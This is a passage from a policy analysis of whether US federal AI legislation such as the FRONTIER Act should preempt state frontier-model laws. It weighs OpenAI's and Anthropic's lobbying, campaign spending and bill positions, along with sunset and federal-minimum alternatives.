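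The July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention state suspensions. According to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Act's limit on other emergency restrictions applies to "any federal actor", so a court could infer that Congress deliberately chose not to limit state actors.

A developer could still argue that a state suspension conflicted with the federal system. For example, the commerce secretary might suspend a model and lift the order after the company fixed the problem, and a state judge might then suspend the model again the next day. A state judge could not weaken a federal order, because *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives a federal court in Washington exclusive power over challenges to emergency orders.

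### Protecting children, and buying audited models

Under the House's June draft, the child-safety law's crisis-line rule would probably survive because a company could add the message to its service without changing the model. The ban on sexual conversations is more vulnerable because a court might treat it as a rule on development if filters worked so poorly that companies could realistically comply only by retraining the model.

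Bullock reads the draft's untested phrase, "specifically regulating", as narrower than "relating to", which can displace any state law connected with a subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", which displaces only laws that name the subject in their text. On that reading, a state could not protect its law from displacement just by writing "chatbot service" where it meant "model".

Ball's draft reverses which of the two rules is at risk. A company could challenge the crisis-line rule if complying required retraining its model, because mental health is one of the draft's four areas. Sexual content is not. The White House framework preserves general laws that protect children, but a law written only for chatbots may not count as general.

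The FRONTIER Act leaves states in control of their own purchases. Even if California lost its general power to require audits, it could still require one from any company that wants to sell to its agencies. This requirement would not bind a developer that didn't want government customers.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treated state bills

The effects in the table do not prove what the companies wanted, but their positions on actual state bills give some indication.

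OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025, it asked for protection from similar laws. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which made it stricter than any state law then in force. OpenAI then lobbied against SB 53, a weaker bill with no audit requirement.

By the time New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI had become friendlier to state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act while repeating their calls for a federal law. The version the governor and legislature agreed on was much closer to SB 53 than the one the legislature had passed in June. The June version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The companies' support for the final act is therefore weak evidence that either would have accepted the original.

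In Illinois, OpenAI first backed a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, then endorsed SB 315 and its audits. In July 2026, Lehane asked states to keep to a few common elements. He acknowledged that lawmakers often add other provisions to win votes, but he thought "chaos at the state level" would not produce durable safety rules.

OpenAI therefore openly wants to limit how much stricter state laws on frontier risk can be than a shared set of rules, although its stated reasons are consistency and safety. It also asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, which would have made a state law stricter. This is evidence that OpenAI does not simply want weak rules. Most of the other state bills it endorsed in 2026 either repeated the common elements or dealt with other subjects.

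Anthropic has a more consistent record of supporting state laws. It opposed the moratorium and the Illinois liability shield, and endorsed SB 53 and SB 315. But in June 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the original RAISE Act as too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies.

The October draft is the best reason not to take the condition for preemption in Amodei's June 2026 package at face value. A text that a company gives lawmakers privately may be better evidence of what it would accept than an essay written for the public. But Anthropic has since conceded that the preemption language needs changing, and it may have included preemption partly because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill without it.

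On balance, Anthropic appears to have accepted displacing some state laws to get a federal one, rather than pursuing displacement as a goal in itself. The evidence for this would be stronger if the company published a revised bill that met its own condition.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Federal disclosure forms list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but not whether they tried to strengthen or weaken those bills.

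Campaign spending is more revealing because a group has to choose whom to support or attack. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025.

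Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending against the sponsor of a state frontier law could discourage other state legislators from proposing one. The targeting of Bores is stronger evidence of the backers' aims than their general statements about innovation, though a donor may support a group without agreeing with all of its choices.

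Andreessen Horowitz's spending fits its public proposals, so the firm had little need to hide an aim to displace state rules on developers. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI because the company describes Brockman's donation as personal. His support for a group that attacked the RAISE Act's author is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later campaign for similar state laws, but it does not prove that the company privately opposed them.

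In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws unless stronger federal ones replace them. The group's leaders are Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is also ARI's president. The group might therefore oppose a weak preemption bill, including one resembling Anthropic's own October draft.

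Industry donors did not get the results they wanted from their spending in the November 2026 elections, and groups favoring safety did better. AI seems to have decided few votes, so the results are better evidence of the political risks of opposing regulation than of which group persuaded voters.

### Relief for themselves or rules for their rivals

Critics of the proposals say companies are offering to do what they already do in exchange for relief from stricter state rules. The duties in the 2025 proposals fit this description well, since OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety frameworks and system cards.

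But existing state laws also require little that these companies were not already doing. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Relief from SB 53 would therefore do little for a company like Anthropic. The main benefit of the exchange would be protection from stronger laws that states might pass later, such as the audit law in the example.

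On the other reading, companies want a common rule because competition puts labs that do voluntary safety work at a disadvantage, which is the reason Anthropic gave when it endorsed SB 53. Bullock cites xAI, which published a bare-bones framework under SB 53. This example suggests that federal quality standards could make a difference even to a company that state law already covers.

This explains why a company might want a federal law, but not why it would want preemption. A federal law that lets states require more would bind rivals just as well. If it requires every lab to test for biological weapons risks, xAI must run the tests whether or not New York can require more. A company that insists on displacing stricter state rules must have another reason, such as the cost of complying with different requirements, doubts about state regulators' expertise, or fear of what states might do next.

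Companies might also accept preemption because they think no bill can pass without it. That was a reasonable view in the summer of 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers. The sponsors of the new House bills either dropped preemption after the Democrats' victory or never included it, so these bills test whether one can pass without it.

The common-rule reading will seem much more plausible if OpenAI and Anthropic support one of these bills without asking for preemption, especially if the bill imposes duties they do not already meet, such as letting government evaluators test models before internal use. If they support a federal law only when it displaces state laws, or support its general aims while lobbying to remove its enforcement powers, the exchange reading will seem more plausible.

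A company that wanted to force careless rivals to improve would have a reason to let an agency raise standards over time. Anthropic's October draft gave no agency that power, which fits this motive poorly. However, Anthropic's June framework tied penalties to global revenue, which would have exposed the company itself to very large fines. A company seeking only low-cost duties would be unlikely to propose such penalties.

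The evidence so far supports the view that both companies are concerned about safety and also want to limit state rules, though the second motive is clearer in OpenAI's case. Anthropic could want its rivals to test more carefully and also want protection from a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI could sincerely worry about catastrophic risk and still prefer not to face a different regulator in every state.

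Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that Congress should judge a federal framework by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI, not by whether it settles every question about state and federal authority. This test has the advantage of not depending on anyone's motives. But if a bill displaces state laws, Congress has to count the oversight the bill removes as well as the oversight it adds.

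### Whether a weak federal law would last

Much of the opposition to preemption comes from the fear that Congress would pass a weak law and never improve it. If a federal law blocked further state action, supporters of stronger rules would have to win in Congress, where they had been least successful, while opponents would only need to prevent a vote.

Congress has displaced a stricter state law before. In 2003 California passed a law that banned most marketing emails to people who had not agreed to receive them and let recipients sue. Before that law took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most of California's law and lets companies send such emails until the recipient opts out. The opt-out rule is still in force more than twenty years later.

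A weak rule on AI could do more harm in less time. Hashim argued that Anthropic's October draft could end the chance of stronger regulation just when stronger state laws were imminent. A federal law can reduce this danger by letting an agency update its requirements, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, but the agency might neglect to do so.

Even a modest federal law could help the federal government start building the expertise that Bullock thinks it lacks, so the lock-in argument does not show that Congress should wait. The danger comes mainly from combining modest duties with permanent limits on the states.

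One answer is to give preemption a sunset date. States would then regain their powers if Congress deadlocked, whereas permanent preemption would keep limiting them.

A sunset can still leave a gap in audit requirements. Under the House's June draft, the federal audit duty would have expired together with preemption. If the president had signed the draft on 1 July 2027, Illinois could have started enforcing its own audit law again on 1 July 2030, provided it had not repealed the law. But the draft barred states from "establishing" laws on development as well as enforcing them, so another state might have had to wait until July 2030 to pass an audit law. That could have left most of the country without an audit requirement for months or longer.

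Congress can also renew a temporary ban. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, and Congress extended the ban several times before making it permanent in 2016. After three years without state AI rules, companies would have a strong reason to ask for the same treatment, and they could seek it in a spending bill that Congress had to pass anyway.

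A federal minimum deals with the problem more directly. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but about 30 states have set higher minimums. Congress's failure to raise it matters less in those states than it would if federal law had capped wages at that level. Similarly, if Congress passed a weak AI law as a minimum and then ignored it for ten years, states could still require audits or let their courts halt dangerous models.

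A federal minimum would not guarantee strong protection. States might decide that Congress had dealt with the problem and stop legislating, or they might lack the experts to enforce a demanding law. A federal minimum would also leave developers with the deadlines and filings they complain about, which differ from state to state. Congress could reduce this burden by letting one report satisfy both federal and state law where the requirements match, while still allowing states to require more.
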